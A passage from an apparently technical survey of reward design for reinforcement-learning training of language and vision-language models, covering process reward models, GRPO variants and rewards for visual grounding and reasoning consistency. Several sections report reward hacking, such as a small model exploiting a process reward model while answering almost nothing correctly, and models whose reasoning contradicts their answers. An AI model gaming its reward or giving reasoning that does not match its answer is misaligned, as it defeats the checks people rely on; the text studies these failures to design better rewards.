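Even a perfect algorithm can learn the wrong thing if the added reward changes which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this cannot happen. Let a state $s$ be everything that matters about the situation, such as the question and the text written so far. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to every step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

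$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The best policy then stays the same for any choice of $\Phi$. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other addition can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting ($\gamma=1$), where the intermediate potentials cancel and the added rewards sum to $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$ over the whole response. All responses to a question begin in the same state, and the end state has a fixed potential of 0, so this sum is the same for every response and doesn't change their ranking. With one score per rollout, GRPO would subtract it with the group mean. A potential-based reward can therefore make a difference only in methods that assign credit to individual steps.

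Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, uses a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle to illustrate what goes wrong without a potential-based reward. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. A potential-based reward would have subtracted the reward for riding towards the goal when the agent rode back.

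Format, length and judge scores, by contrast, give different totals to different responses to the same question. They aren't always harmful. If a response can be both right and well formed, the highest total still goes to a right answer. The guarantee fails when the terms compete. With equal weights and a limit of 4,000 tokens, a right answer that needs 5,000 tokens scores 1, and so does a short wrong one. A judge that favors fluent writing can rank a polished false caption above a clumsy true one.

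Giving the extra reward only to right answers prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a right one, but the method with the highest average reward may still not be the most accurate. Suppose long reasoning is right 60% of the time and short reasoning 50%. If a short right answer gets a reward of 2, a long right answer gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 1.0 for short reasoning and 0.6 for long, so the reward favors the less accurate method.

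The theorem also concerns only the best policy, not how a particular algorithm behaves during training. Wang's prediction reward looked like a potential difference, but the theorem did not cover it because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. The prediction reward could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, compared with 10 points for success. However, GRPO normalized the rewards of single steps, and at that scale the prediction reward was large enough to reduce the success rate to almost zero.

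## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Checking only the final answer rewards correct answers that come from faulty reasoning, which are common in text mathematics, at least. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 responses from a seven-billion-parameter model and had Claude check the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26% of the responses with correct answers.

The methods below score the reasoning itself, on problems that a model solves in a single response. (Rewards for single turns in long tasks with tools come later.)

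### Where step scores come from

Step rewards can come from a trained process reward model (PRM). Training one requires many solutions with each step labelled right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues collected such labels from people. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) generated them automatically for visual mathematics in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, usually called URSA after its models.

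The team behind URSA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter VLM, searched about 553,000 of the model's wrong solutions for the first wrong step. To test a step, they sampled several continuations from that point and counted the step as sound if at least one reached the right answer. They tested the middle step first, then the middle of the half that had to contain the error, and so on, which takes only three tests for an eight-step solution.

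This test can miss a misread diagram, because a continuation may still reach the right answer by luck. The team therefore added about 302,000 solutions containing deliberate misreadings. To make each one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed a detail in a correct solution to something easily confused with it, continued reasoning from there, and labelled every later step as wrong.

On MathVerse, the finished PRM was better than majority vote at choosing between solutions. URSA-8B scored 45.7% with one attempt, 50.7% by majority vote over 32 attempts, and 55.0% when the PRM chose one of the 32. The score was 53.9% with a PRM trained without the planted misreadings.

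A second source is a judge model that grades reasoning against written criteria. In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter VLM to score 470,331 responses on a scale from 0 to 1 for qualities such as sound logic and lack of redundancy. They then trained a three-billion-parameter judge to reproduce the scores, using a balanced third of the data. The judge gives one score to the reasoning as a whole. They avoided scoring individual steps because they expected a model to exploit step scores by repeating valid steps or inserting empty ones.

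The third source needs no scoring model. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cuts a rollout off after each step, has the model being trained finish it four times, and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. For example, if a rollout on the sales chart reads the 2021 bar correctly and three of four continuations reach the right answer, 40, that step scores 0.75. If the rollout then misreads the 2023 bar and only one of four continuations reaches 40, that step scores 0.25, and the drop shows where the mistake is.

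### Adding the scores to the reward

Luo and colleagues first tried two simple ways of using their PRM in GRPO. One added the average step score to the answer reward, and the other gave every step its own score alongside the answer reward. Both ended up scoring below plain GRPO on 500 held-out problems. The model quickly learned to write steps that the PRM scored highly, but these steps did not lead to correct answers more often.

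Responses also became shorter and had fewer steps. Luo and colleagues trace this to the labels. In a wrong solution, the steps after the first error rarely lead to a right answer, so late steps are labeled as bad more often than early ones, and the PRM learns to give late steps lower scores. The model being trained can then raise its average score by stopping early. If four steps score 0.94, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, their average is 0.81, but the first two alone average 0.92.

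In text mathematics, Ye, Yu and colleagues saw the opposite. When they added the average step score to the answer reward, responses grew uncontrollably and filled with verbose, repetitive steps. Outputs also lost almost all their variety, and accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO on all three models they trained. Averaging could explain both this result and the opposite one, since an extra step raises the average whenever its score is above the current average. Averaging therefore favours short responses when the PRM gives late steps low scores, and long responses when it gives safe restatements high scores.

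Leaving out the answer reward can be much worse. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a text model with 1.5 billion parameters only on the product of a PRM's step scores. It averaged 10.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for plain GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter model lost only about one point. The smaller model was reward hacking in the strict sense. Its responses scored 0.51 on average with the PRM used in training but 0.03 with a second PRM, and fewer than 2% of the answers were right.

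So a PRM can work well for selecting solutions but poorly as a training reward. When it is used to pick among 32 ordinary solutions, its scores only need to be accurate for solutions the model would write anyway. Training on those scores pushes the model towards whatever solutions the PRM scores too highly.

### Penalizing only a sharp drop

Luo and colleagues then looked for a part of the PRM's output that stayed reliable during training. They found two: its choice of the best of several solutions, and sharp drops in score from one step to the next, which continued to be a good sign of a wrong answer. Their method, process-supervised GRPO (PS-GRPO), uses only the drops. With $s_{i,j}$ for the score of step $j$ in rollout $i$, the largest relative drop is

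$$\delta_i = \max_j \frac{s_{i,j}-s_{i,j+1}}{s_{i,j}},$$

and the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, } \delta_i < 0.3\\ 0.5 & \text{right answer, } \delta_i \ge 0.3\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

A rollout with step scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.55 has a largest drop of 0.35/0.85, or 41%, so a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5. A slow decline over many steps does not reduce the reward, which is how the method avoids the bias towards short responses. High scores do not raise the reward, so training does not encourage padding a solution with steps that the PRM scores highly.

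In a group with one clean right answer, one right answer with a drop, and two wrong answers, the answer with the drop still gets a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the clean answer. If all four answers are right and one has a drop, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the answer with the drop gets an advantage of −1.73. Plain GRPO would make no update for this group. PS-GRPO therefore gets a training signal from easy questions, but if the PRM flags a drop by mistake, a right answer gets this same negative advantage, however small the penalty.

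Training on 15,000 problems raised URSA-8B's average over six benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.2. Luo and colleagues put the relative improvement at 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO with the same data and number of rollouts. That would place plain GRPO at about 56.4, so the PRM contributed a little under two points. They also varied the two settings:

| Penalty | Drop threshold | Average |
|---|---|---|
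| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 56.3 |

With a penalty of 1, a right answer with a drop gets the same reward as a wrong one, and the benefit disappears. All the other settings beat the estimate for plain GRPO by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The main reported result uses the best of the six settings, as measured on the same benchmarks, so another team's gain may be closer to the lower end of that range.

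### Other ways to limit a fallible scorer

Fan and colleagues do add their judge's score to the reward, but they reduce its weight when it looks unreliable. For each question, they compare the judge's average score for rollouts with right answers, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, with its average for rollouts with wrong answers, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The reward is

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{ans}} + \alpha\,\tau\,e^{-n/N}J_i,\qquad \tau=\min\big(1,\ e^{\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}}\big),$$

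where $J_i$ is the judge's score, $\alpha$ its basic weight, $n$ the current training step and $N$ the total number of steps. The trust weight $\tau$ stays at 1 as long as right answers get the better scores on average. It needs no extra sampling, because GRPO has already generated the group.

Both safeguards are mild. If the judge scores wrong answers 0.2 higher than correct ones, which is a serious failure on a scale from 0 to 1, $\tau$ only falls to 0.82. It can never fall below 0.37, and the fading factor also ends at 0.37 rather than zero. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the judge's score still varies, so it alone determines the update. Neither safeguard has any effect in that case, because GRPO's normalization cancels the weight on that score.

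The full method still does better than plain GRPO. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO raised the MathVista score from 67.5 to 69.9, and the full method raised it to 71.3. On MathVerse, the starting model scored 44.0, GRPO 45.3 and the full method 48.8. These comparisons test the judge, the trust weight and the fading together.

VeriGate, from May 2026, uses the PRM only for groups of rollouts in which every answer is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong answers get the ordinary GRPO update, because the answer check already distinguishes their rollouts, and groups with only right answers get no update. On a standard set of competition problems, every answer was wrong for 46% of questions before training and still for 40% after one pass of plain GRPO.

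In those groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the rollout, so that a step gets credit for what it leads to. It then normalizes these sums over all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if all the sums for a question are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. The protection is limited, because a trick that raises one rollout's score above the others still increases its advantages.

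Summing the step scores before normalizing also favours longer solutions. If one wrong solution has two steps and another has four, and every step scores 0.5, the sums at the first step are 1.0 and 2.0. The first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of +1.72 and that of the shorter one gets −0.16, although the PRM rated every step the same. DeepSeekMath's version avoids this by normalizing the step scores first, so that an average step adds nothing.

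All of VeriGate's experiments use text models. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks for the smaller one.

| Training, 1.5 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO | 26.6 |
| PRM product only | 10.0 |
| PRM product, used only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every question | 21.7 |
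| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the PRM. The restriction made even the crude product score effective, and the more elaborate step advantages added about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a seven-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative gains. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems, solving three problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. In points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6, and a variant without any PRM achieves more than half of the 3.0-point gain.

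The PRM cannot overrule the answer check, but VeriGate relies on the PRM for exactly the problems that are too hard for the model. In Agrawal and colleagues' own measurements, PRM scores match correctness reasonably well on easier problems but poorly on the hardest set.

Ye, Yu and colleagues use the PRM to select training rollouts instead of including it in the reward. Their method, the process consistency filter (PROF), samples more rollouts than it needs, then keeps those with right answers and the highest average step scores, along with about as many with wrong answers, chosen either at random or for their low scores. GRPO then trains on the selected rollouts with an ordinary answer reward. The next section covers a related idea, in which a judge ranks whole correct responses. The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, again for text models.

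| Model | GRPO | Step scores added to reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, low-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Using PRM scores as a filter improved results in five of six cases, although the same kind of score had made results worse when used as a reward. Because the PRM score is not part of the reward, it can never give a wrong answer a positive advantage. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter PRM with one of 1.5 billion lowered the larger Qwen model's score by only about a point. Since the extra rollouts require a lot of compute, Ye, Yu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute, and PROF still led.

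The filter is not very precise, though. When it dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct answers, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the PROF model and 8% of those from the GRPO model.

### When every step can be checked exactly

These designs all work around the PRM's mistakes. In two experiments on small text models, the correct steps are known in advance, so the results suggest what happens without such mistakes.

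Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on each other, so a program could verify every step. They trained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Adding the step check to the reward raised accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. A weight of 0.8 on the steps and 0.2 on the answer worked well, as did rewarding the answer only if every step was right. But their accuracy measure also requires every step to be right, which gives a model trained on step checks an advantage.

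In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model a process reward for the share of its steps whose calculations matched the reference solutions to grade-school problems, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. GPT-4o judged errors in a smaller set of 45 responses per model. The last column shows how many of those 45 had logically valid reasoning throughout.

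| Weight of steps in reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning. Palandye and colleagues' results show lower step validity for this model, although their abstract claims it was higher. The model's solutions were long, sometimes repeated steps, and often contradicted themselves. The reward is for matching individual calculations, so it does not depend on whether they fit together. Each result comes from one training run, so the dip at a weight of 0.1 may be noise. The ten-point gap in accuracy is less likely to be noise, but the last calculation in these reference solutions is normally the answer, so even the pure step reward partly rewards a correct answer.

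### Step scores computed from final answers

*ProcessThinker*, from June 2026, goes further in this direction with a VLM. Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 19,000 video questions with reasoning split into tagged steps, then ran GRPO on 1,250 more. The process reward of a rollout is the average of its step scores, over at most six steps:

$$R^{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k,\qquad c_k = \frac{\text{continuations from step } k \text{ with the right answer}}{4}.$$

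The table gives accuracy on four video benchmarks.

| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Supervised only | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Then outcome reward | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Then outcome and process | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Then process reward only | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

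Process-only training beat outcome-only training on every benchmark, by 2.2 points on average. However, the process rewards also depend on checking final answers. Each step's score is the number of correct final answers the model reaches from that step, judged by the same check that the outcome reward uses. A step that misreads the video therefore scores well if the model still tends to reach the right answer from it.

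The method also doesn't give credit to single steps, because it averages the step scores into one number per rollout and GRPO applies that number to every token. The average is still a finer measure of how promising the whole rollout was. Two rollouts with wrong answers can now get different scores if one of them was on track until the end. But a process score below 0.5 triggers a penalty that exactly cancels the method's small bonus for using more steps. In the process-only run, all rollouts scoring below 0.5 therefore get the same reward apart from format points, and a question that is hard from the first step to the last still produces almost no signal.

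This finer measure requires a lot of sampling. With four rollouts per question, six steps per rollout and four continuations per step, one question needs 96 continuations. The outcome-only run used only the four rollouts. If the model is right a quarter of the time, 32% of groups of four have identical answer rewards, but only 1% of groups of sixteen do. A larger group might therefore have closed part of the gap, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much scoring the steps contributed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the extra sampling and the noise in scores from four continuations.

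### The process reward already inside GRPO

Plain GRPO contains a score much like this one. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the fact that rollouts for the same question often begin with the same words. In the chart example, suppose rollouts A, B and C open with the same correct reading of the 2021 bar, while D misreads it. Only A and B reach the right answer, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO pushes the shared opening up in A and B and down in C, for an average of +1/3. The misreading appears only in D and gets −1.

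The theorem makes this general. For a token $t$ in a rollout, let $\bar R_t$ be the average final reward of all rollouts in the group that are identical up to and including that token. Then the GRPO objective is exactly equal to one that gives the token the advantage

$$A_t = \frac{\bar R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

For the shared opening, $\bar R_t$ is 2/3, and (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) is again 1/3. The proof uses the fact that identical openings have identical token probabilities, so only the sum of their advantages matters. Replacing each advantage with the average leaves that sum unchanged.

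Sullivan and Koller's result assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, as in DAPO, rather than within each rollout first. (With the original averaging, longer rollouts would count for less in $\bar R_t$.) It also assumes that the model makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The result is of interest only when rollouts share openings, since otherwise $\bar R_t$ is just the rollout's own reward. In their runs on text mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had some overlap, though a single shared first word is enough to count. The overlap was greater late in training, when the model's responses had become more alike.

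They also argue that GRPO is flawed because it counts a shared opening once for every rollout that contains it. If a good solution shares its opening with several bad ones, training can suppress the opening and the good solution with it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, counts each shared stretch once. It raised the average on five text benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% in one comparison and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another, but made little difference to a weaker model. The first gain is partly due to a poor baseline, since plain GRPO scored below the untrained model's 51.8%. λ-GRPO also changes what training optimizes, because GRPO's update follows the average reward only if each opening is counted as often as the model writes it.

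The theorem shows that GRPO can distinguish between steps wherever rollouts branch from a common opening, which weakens one common argument for PRMs. At those steps, $\bar R_t$ is the same kind of estimate that Wu and colleagues obtain by forcing four branches at every step. A method that computes step scores from final answers therefore adds samples but no new kind of information. Sullivan and Koller also question whether GRPO needs to be adapted to step-level rewards at all.

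That claim is too strong for images. Once a rollout no longer matches any other word for word, all its remaining tokens share one score, and in a long response this can happen after the first sentence. The hidden reward also vanishes when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because it is computed from the answer rewards. Most importantly, the hidden reward cannot mark a misreading as a mistake if the rollouts that contain it end in the right answer. A PRM trained on Luo and colleagues' planted misreadings can do this to some extent, because the labels depend on what the diagram shows and not on whether the final answer is right.

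## Rewards for visual evidence and for agreement between reasoning and answer

Rewarding a model for correct answers can also make it more likely to argue for one answer and then give another. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera, with a reward that weighted answer and format equally. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses whose reasoning contradicts the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model argued for "lamp" and then gave the correct answer, "box".

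One possible cause is that the model is more accurate on these scenes without reasoning. Before any training, it scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first. If a correct answer follows bad reasoning, the answer reward reinforces ignoring the reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their results.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found the same drift on mathematics and general questions. When they trained the same base model on ViRL39K, contradictions rose from 6% of responses at step 60 to 19% at step 140. They also measured what they call reliability-conditioned accuracy, which counts a right answer only if the reasoning doesn't contradict it. It barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%.

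The rate of contradictions varies widely between runs. A second answer-only run on the same data ended at 8.2%. When Jia and colleagues trained on text-only arithmetic problems instead, contradictions on the visual benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4% and accuracy still rose by almost three points, so answer rewards don't always increase contradictions. Multiple-choice questions seem to encourage them, because a model can pick the nearest option when its reasoning leads to a value that isn't listed.

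### Consistency and grounding as constraints

To prevent contradictions and misreadings, Kancheti and colleagues add three rewards.

The consistency reward is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as following from the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The judge receives no image, so reasoning that misreads a chart still counts as consistent if the answer follows from it.

For the sentence-level grounding reward, a judge that receives the image marks each sentence that makes a visual claim as correct or incorrect. The reward is the share of these sentences marked correct.

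The box reward compares the boxes the model writes in its reasoning with annotated boxes. A program pairs them to get the highest total overlap, then divides that total by the number of predicted or annotated boxes, whichever is larger, so extra and missing boxes both lower the reward. The reward applies only to training questions with annotated boxes.

The model receives the consistency and sentence rewards only when its answer is right. Otherwise, it could earn them for coherent, accurate descriptions even when its answers were wrong, and training could make its answers less accurate.

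Each reward has a minimum average that training should reach: 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for sentences and 0.7 for boxes. The method normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, and multiplies its advantage by a number $\lambda_k$ before adding it to the advantage for answer and format. After each batch, the multiplier changes:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the minimum and $\bar c_k$ is the batch average. The multiplier starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 5. The consistency multiplier falls when more than 95% of the right answers in a batch are consistent. If 75% are consistent, it rises by 0.01, so a hundred such batches would raise it from 1 to 2.

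Kancheti and colleagues call these hard constraints, but the model can fail to meet them. The final sentence score on the test benchmarks was 86.0%, compared with 72.7% for plain GRPO. This is below 95%, though the test used different questions and a different judge.

The table compares this method with simpler ways of combining the rewards. The added and multiplied versions use only the consistency and box rewards.

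| Training | Accuracy | Contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.17% | 26.1% |
| Extra rewards added | 64.97% | 4.2% |
| Extra rewards multiplied | 63.47% | 19.6% |
| Normalized separately, consistency only | 66.16% | 0.5% |
| Normalized separately, all three, fixed multipliers | 66.32% | 1.1% |
| Normalized separately, all three, changing multipliers | 67.16% | 1.7% |

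(The abstract gives a baseline of 24.5% contradictory responses, but the results table and training curve have 26.1%.)

Adding the rewards together removed most of the contradictions, and any loss of accuracy was too small to measure. Multiplying them worked badly, which is hard to explain because a correct answer that contradicts its reasoning then earns no answer reward.

Kancheti and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. With benchmarks of this size, the choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the 0.8-point gain from changing the multipliers may be noise. The two-point gain over plain GRPO is more convincing, although more than half of it comes from one benchmark, MindCube. The drop in contradictions is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

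Separate normalization doesn't prevent the problem they use to explain its benefit. They argue that adding the rewards first can erase the consistency signal, because subtracting the group mean removes a score that all rollouts share. Normalizing the consistency scores separately also subtracts their mean, so it removes the shared score too. The two methods also give the same result when only consistency varies. If one answer in a group of five correct answers contradicts its reasoning, it gets a normalized reward of −2 and the others get +0.5 with either method.

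The methods differ only when several rewards vary at once, because normalizing each reward separately changes its relative weight. In this made-up example, all five answers in the group are correct and every multiplier is 1.

| Rollout | Consistent | Box overlap | Add first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | +0.70 | +1.72 |
| B, C and D | yes | 0.60 | +0.43 | −0.32 |
| E | no | 0.70 | −1.99 | −0.78 |

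If the rewards are added before normalization, consistency determines almost all of the advantage, whereas if each is normalized first, a difference of 0.1 in box overlap is enough to give three consistent answers a negative advantage. The benefit in the experiments must therefore come from the relative scale of the rewards. The missing sentence reward cannot explain it, because consistency alone, normalized separately, also beat the added version. Other weights in the plain sum might have worked as well, but Kancheti and colleagues report only equal weights of one third.

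### Ranking the right answers

A judge may find it easier to compare responses than to give each one a score. Jia and colleagues therefore show a judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all the right rollouts for a question at once. The judge sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. If there are $n$ right rollouts, each gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1},$$

where $b_i$ is the number of right rollouts ranked below it and $c_i$ is the number tied with it. The method subtracts the average of these scores and adds the result to the answer reward of 1.

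Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the wrong answers get 0. The group mean is 0.5, so D's advantage is zero and the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. A wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. If all eight answers are right, the ranking still provides a training signal, while plain GRPO provides none.

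The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each.

| Training | Accuracy | Right but contradictory | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer and PRM | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer and separate judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

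The 7.3-point gain over answer-only training would fall to 4.8 points if the baseline were the second answer-only run on the same data, which reached a reliability-conditioned accuracy of 49.9%.

Jia and colleagues attribute ranking's 2.4-point lead over separate scoring to the comparison between responses. But ranking also covers only right answers, while separate scoring includes wrong ones, so a persuasive wrong answer can earn 1 point, as much as a badly argued right one. Restricting the ranking to right answers may explain some or all of the lead. To separate the two effects, they would have to test separate scoring on right answers only.

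They also ran the judge four times on the same responses and found that rankings were more stable than scores, with an average variance of 0.016 compared with 0.026. This comparison has a similar flaw. Wrong answers always get a ranking reward of 0, so including them would automatically lower the average variance for rankings.

The ranking judge receives no image either. It can detect a gap in an argument, but it may rank a clear argument based on a misread diagram above a clumsy one based on a correct reading.

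### Accurate description as a condition

Li, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, use a text-only judge to catch misreadings by giving it a description of the image. Google's Gemini writes the descriptions before training. The judge compares each rollout with a stored reference response and gives a visual score $v$ of 1 if the rollout is more faithful to the description, or 0 if it is not. This score multiplies the whole reward:

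$$R = v\,(0.9\,R^{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,R^{\text{fmt}})$$

The method can rank a wrong answer above a right one. A right answer with a visual score of 0 gets no reward, while a wrong answer in the correct format gets a reward of 0.1 if it describes the image well.

They compared this condition with two milder designs. One adds a bonus of 0.5 when the answer is right and the description is faithful, and the other includes the visual score in a weighted sum. The table gives accuracy for the seven-billion-parameter model.

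| Reward | MMMU | MathVerse | MMStar | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 57.8 | 45.9 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 |
| Bonus | 59.3 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 61.6 |
| Weighted sum | 58.6 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 72.5 | 61.4 |
| Condition | 59.3 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 61.9 |

The three designs' averages are within half a point of each other, so the choice between them matters little here, though the condition gave the steadiest accuracy during training. It also raised the HallusionBench score from 66.7 to 70.9, but Li, Hui and colleagues don't report that score for the other two designs. The condition worked in this experiment, but multiplied rewards did poorly in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment, and the URSA team found that a full penalty for suspicious steps removed the benefit of their PRM. The success of such a reward probably depends more on how accurate the verdict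 is than on the multiplication.

The judge's verdicts matched people's on just over 88% of the visual errors in a sample of 100 geometry responses. Up to one verdict in eight may therefore be wrong, and a wrong verdict can cancel the entire reward for a good response.

The benefit almost disappeared on a stronger model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, plain GRPO averaged 70.2 over five benchmarks and the visual condition averaged 70.3. Li, Hui and colleagues attribute this to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the model beats the reference every time, every rollout gets a visual score of 1, and the reward is the same as in plain GRPO. If the reference always wins, every rollout gets 0 and the model learns nothing. The references therefore have to improve along with the model.

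### Pointing to the evidence

Annotated locations can be used to check reasoning without relying on a judge's opinion of it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained Gemma3-4B, a four-billion-parameter VLM, to mark each important object in its reasoning with a box or a point. Before training, they used a segmentation model to locate about 72,000 objects. During training, a small VLM only matches objects named in the reasoning to the stored ones, and a program scores the predicted locations.

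All the models compared had already learned from examples to write boxes or points, so the effect of the reward is easy to isolate. Adding the box reward raised accuracy on all six counting and spatial benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The point reward brought no clear gain, with changes between −0.7 and +0.6 percentage points. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that points give a coarser signal, because overlap increases gradually as a box gets closer to the object, while the point reward is the same anywhere inside the object.

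They also report much larger gains over a model that reasons without marking objects. That baseline is poor because its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and it ended up less accurate than the untrained model.

A location reward checks where the model points but not what it claims to find there. On the sales chart, a perfect box around the 2023 bar earns full credit even if the next sentence gives the wrong height. Extra boxes cost nothing in this method, up to a fixed limit, because the stored list may leave out useful evidence. (A simpler reward that looks for expected keywords in the reasoning comes up in a later section.)

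### Testing a description without the image

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the work of preparing boxes or descriptions and the hardware needed to host a judge by using the model being trained to check its own image descriptions. The model first writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and answer. In a second pass, it receives only the question and the description, and earns a visual reward if it still answers correctly. This method increased training time by about a fifth.

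| Base model | Answer reward | With visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0 | 49.5 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks, and both columns use the same 47,000 training questions. The visual reward helped all three models. The reported gain was larger on the spatial benchmark OmniSpatial, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 31.1 to 44.2. However, Kancheti and colleagues measured 45.2 for the same model without any training, so the low baseline is probably due to the prompt or the scoring.

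A right answer in the second pass does not prove the description is accurate, since misreadings can cancel out, as in the sales chart. A description also earns the reward if it simply states the answer. As the blind-training experiments showed, many training questions can be answered without a description.

Li, Yu and colleagues checked for this by counting how often a model gave the right answer even though Gemini could not reach it from the model's description. They report that the visual reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% on the seven-billion-parameter model, but the seven benchmark rates in their table average 8.7% both with and without the reward. On the three-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%. The reward improved accuracy but did not clearly reduce this kind of shortcut.

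The update may be part of the reason. In the published formula, the visual reward applies to the tokens the model writes in the second pass. The description is an input to that pass, so the reward would train the model to answer from descriptions but not to write better ones. The code may differ from the formula.

### Measuring how much the image matters

Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VIG*, need neither a second answer nor a judge. They run the model over its finished response twice, once with the image and once without, and compare how uncertain it is about each token. The visual information gain of token $t$ is

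$$g_t = H_t^{\text{without image}} - H_t^{\text{with image}},$$

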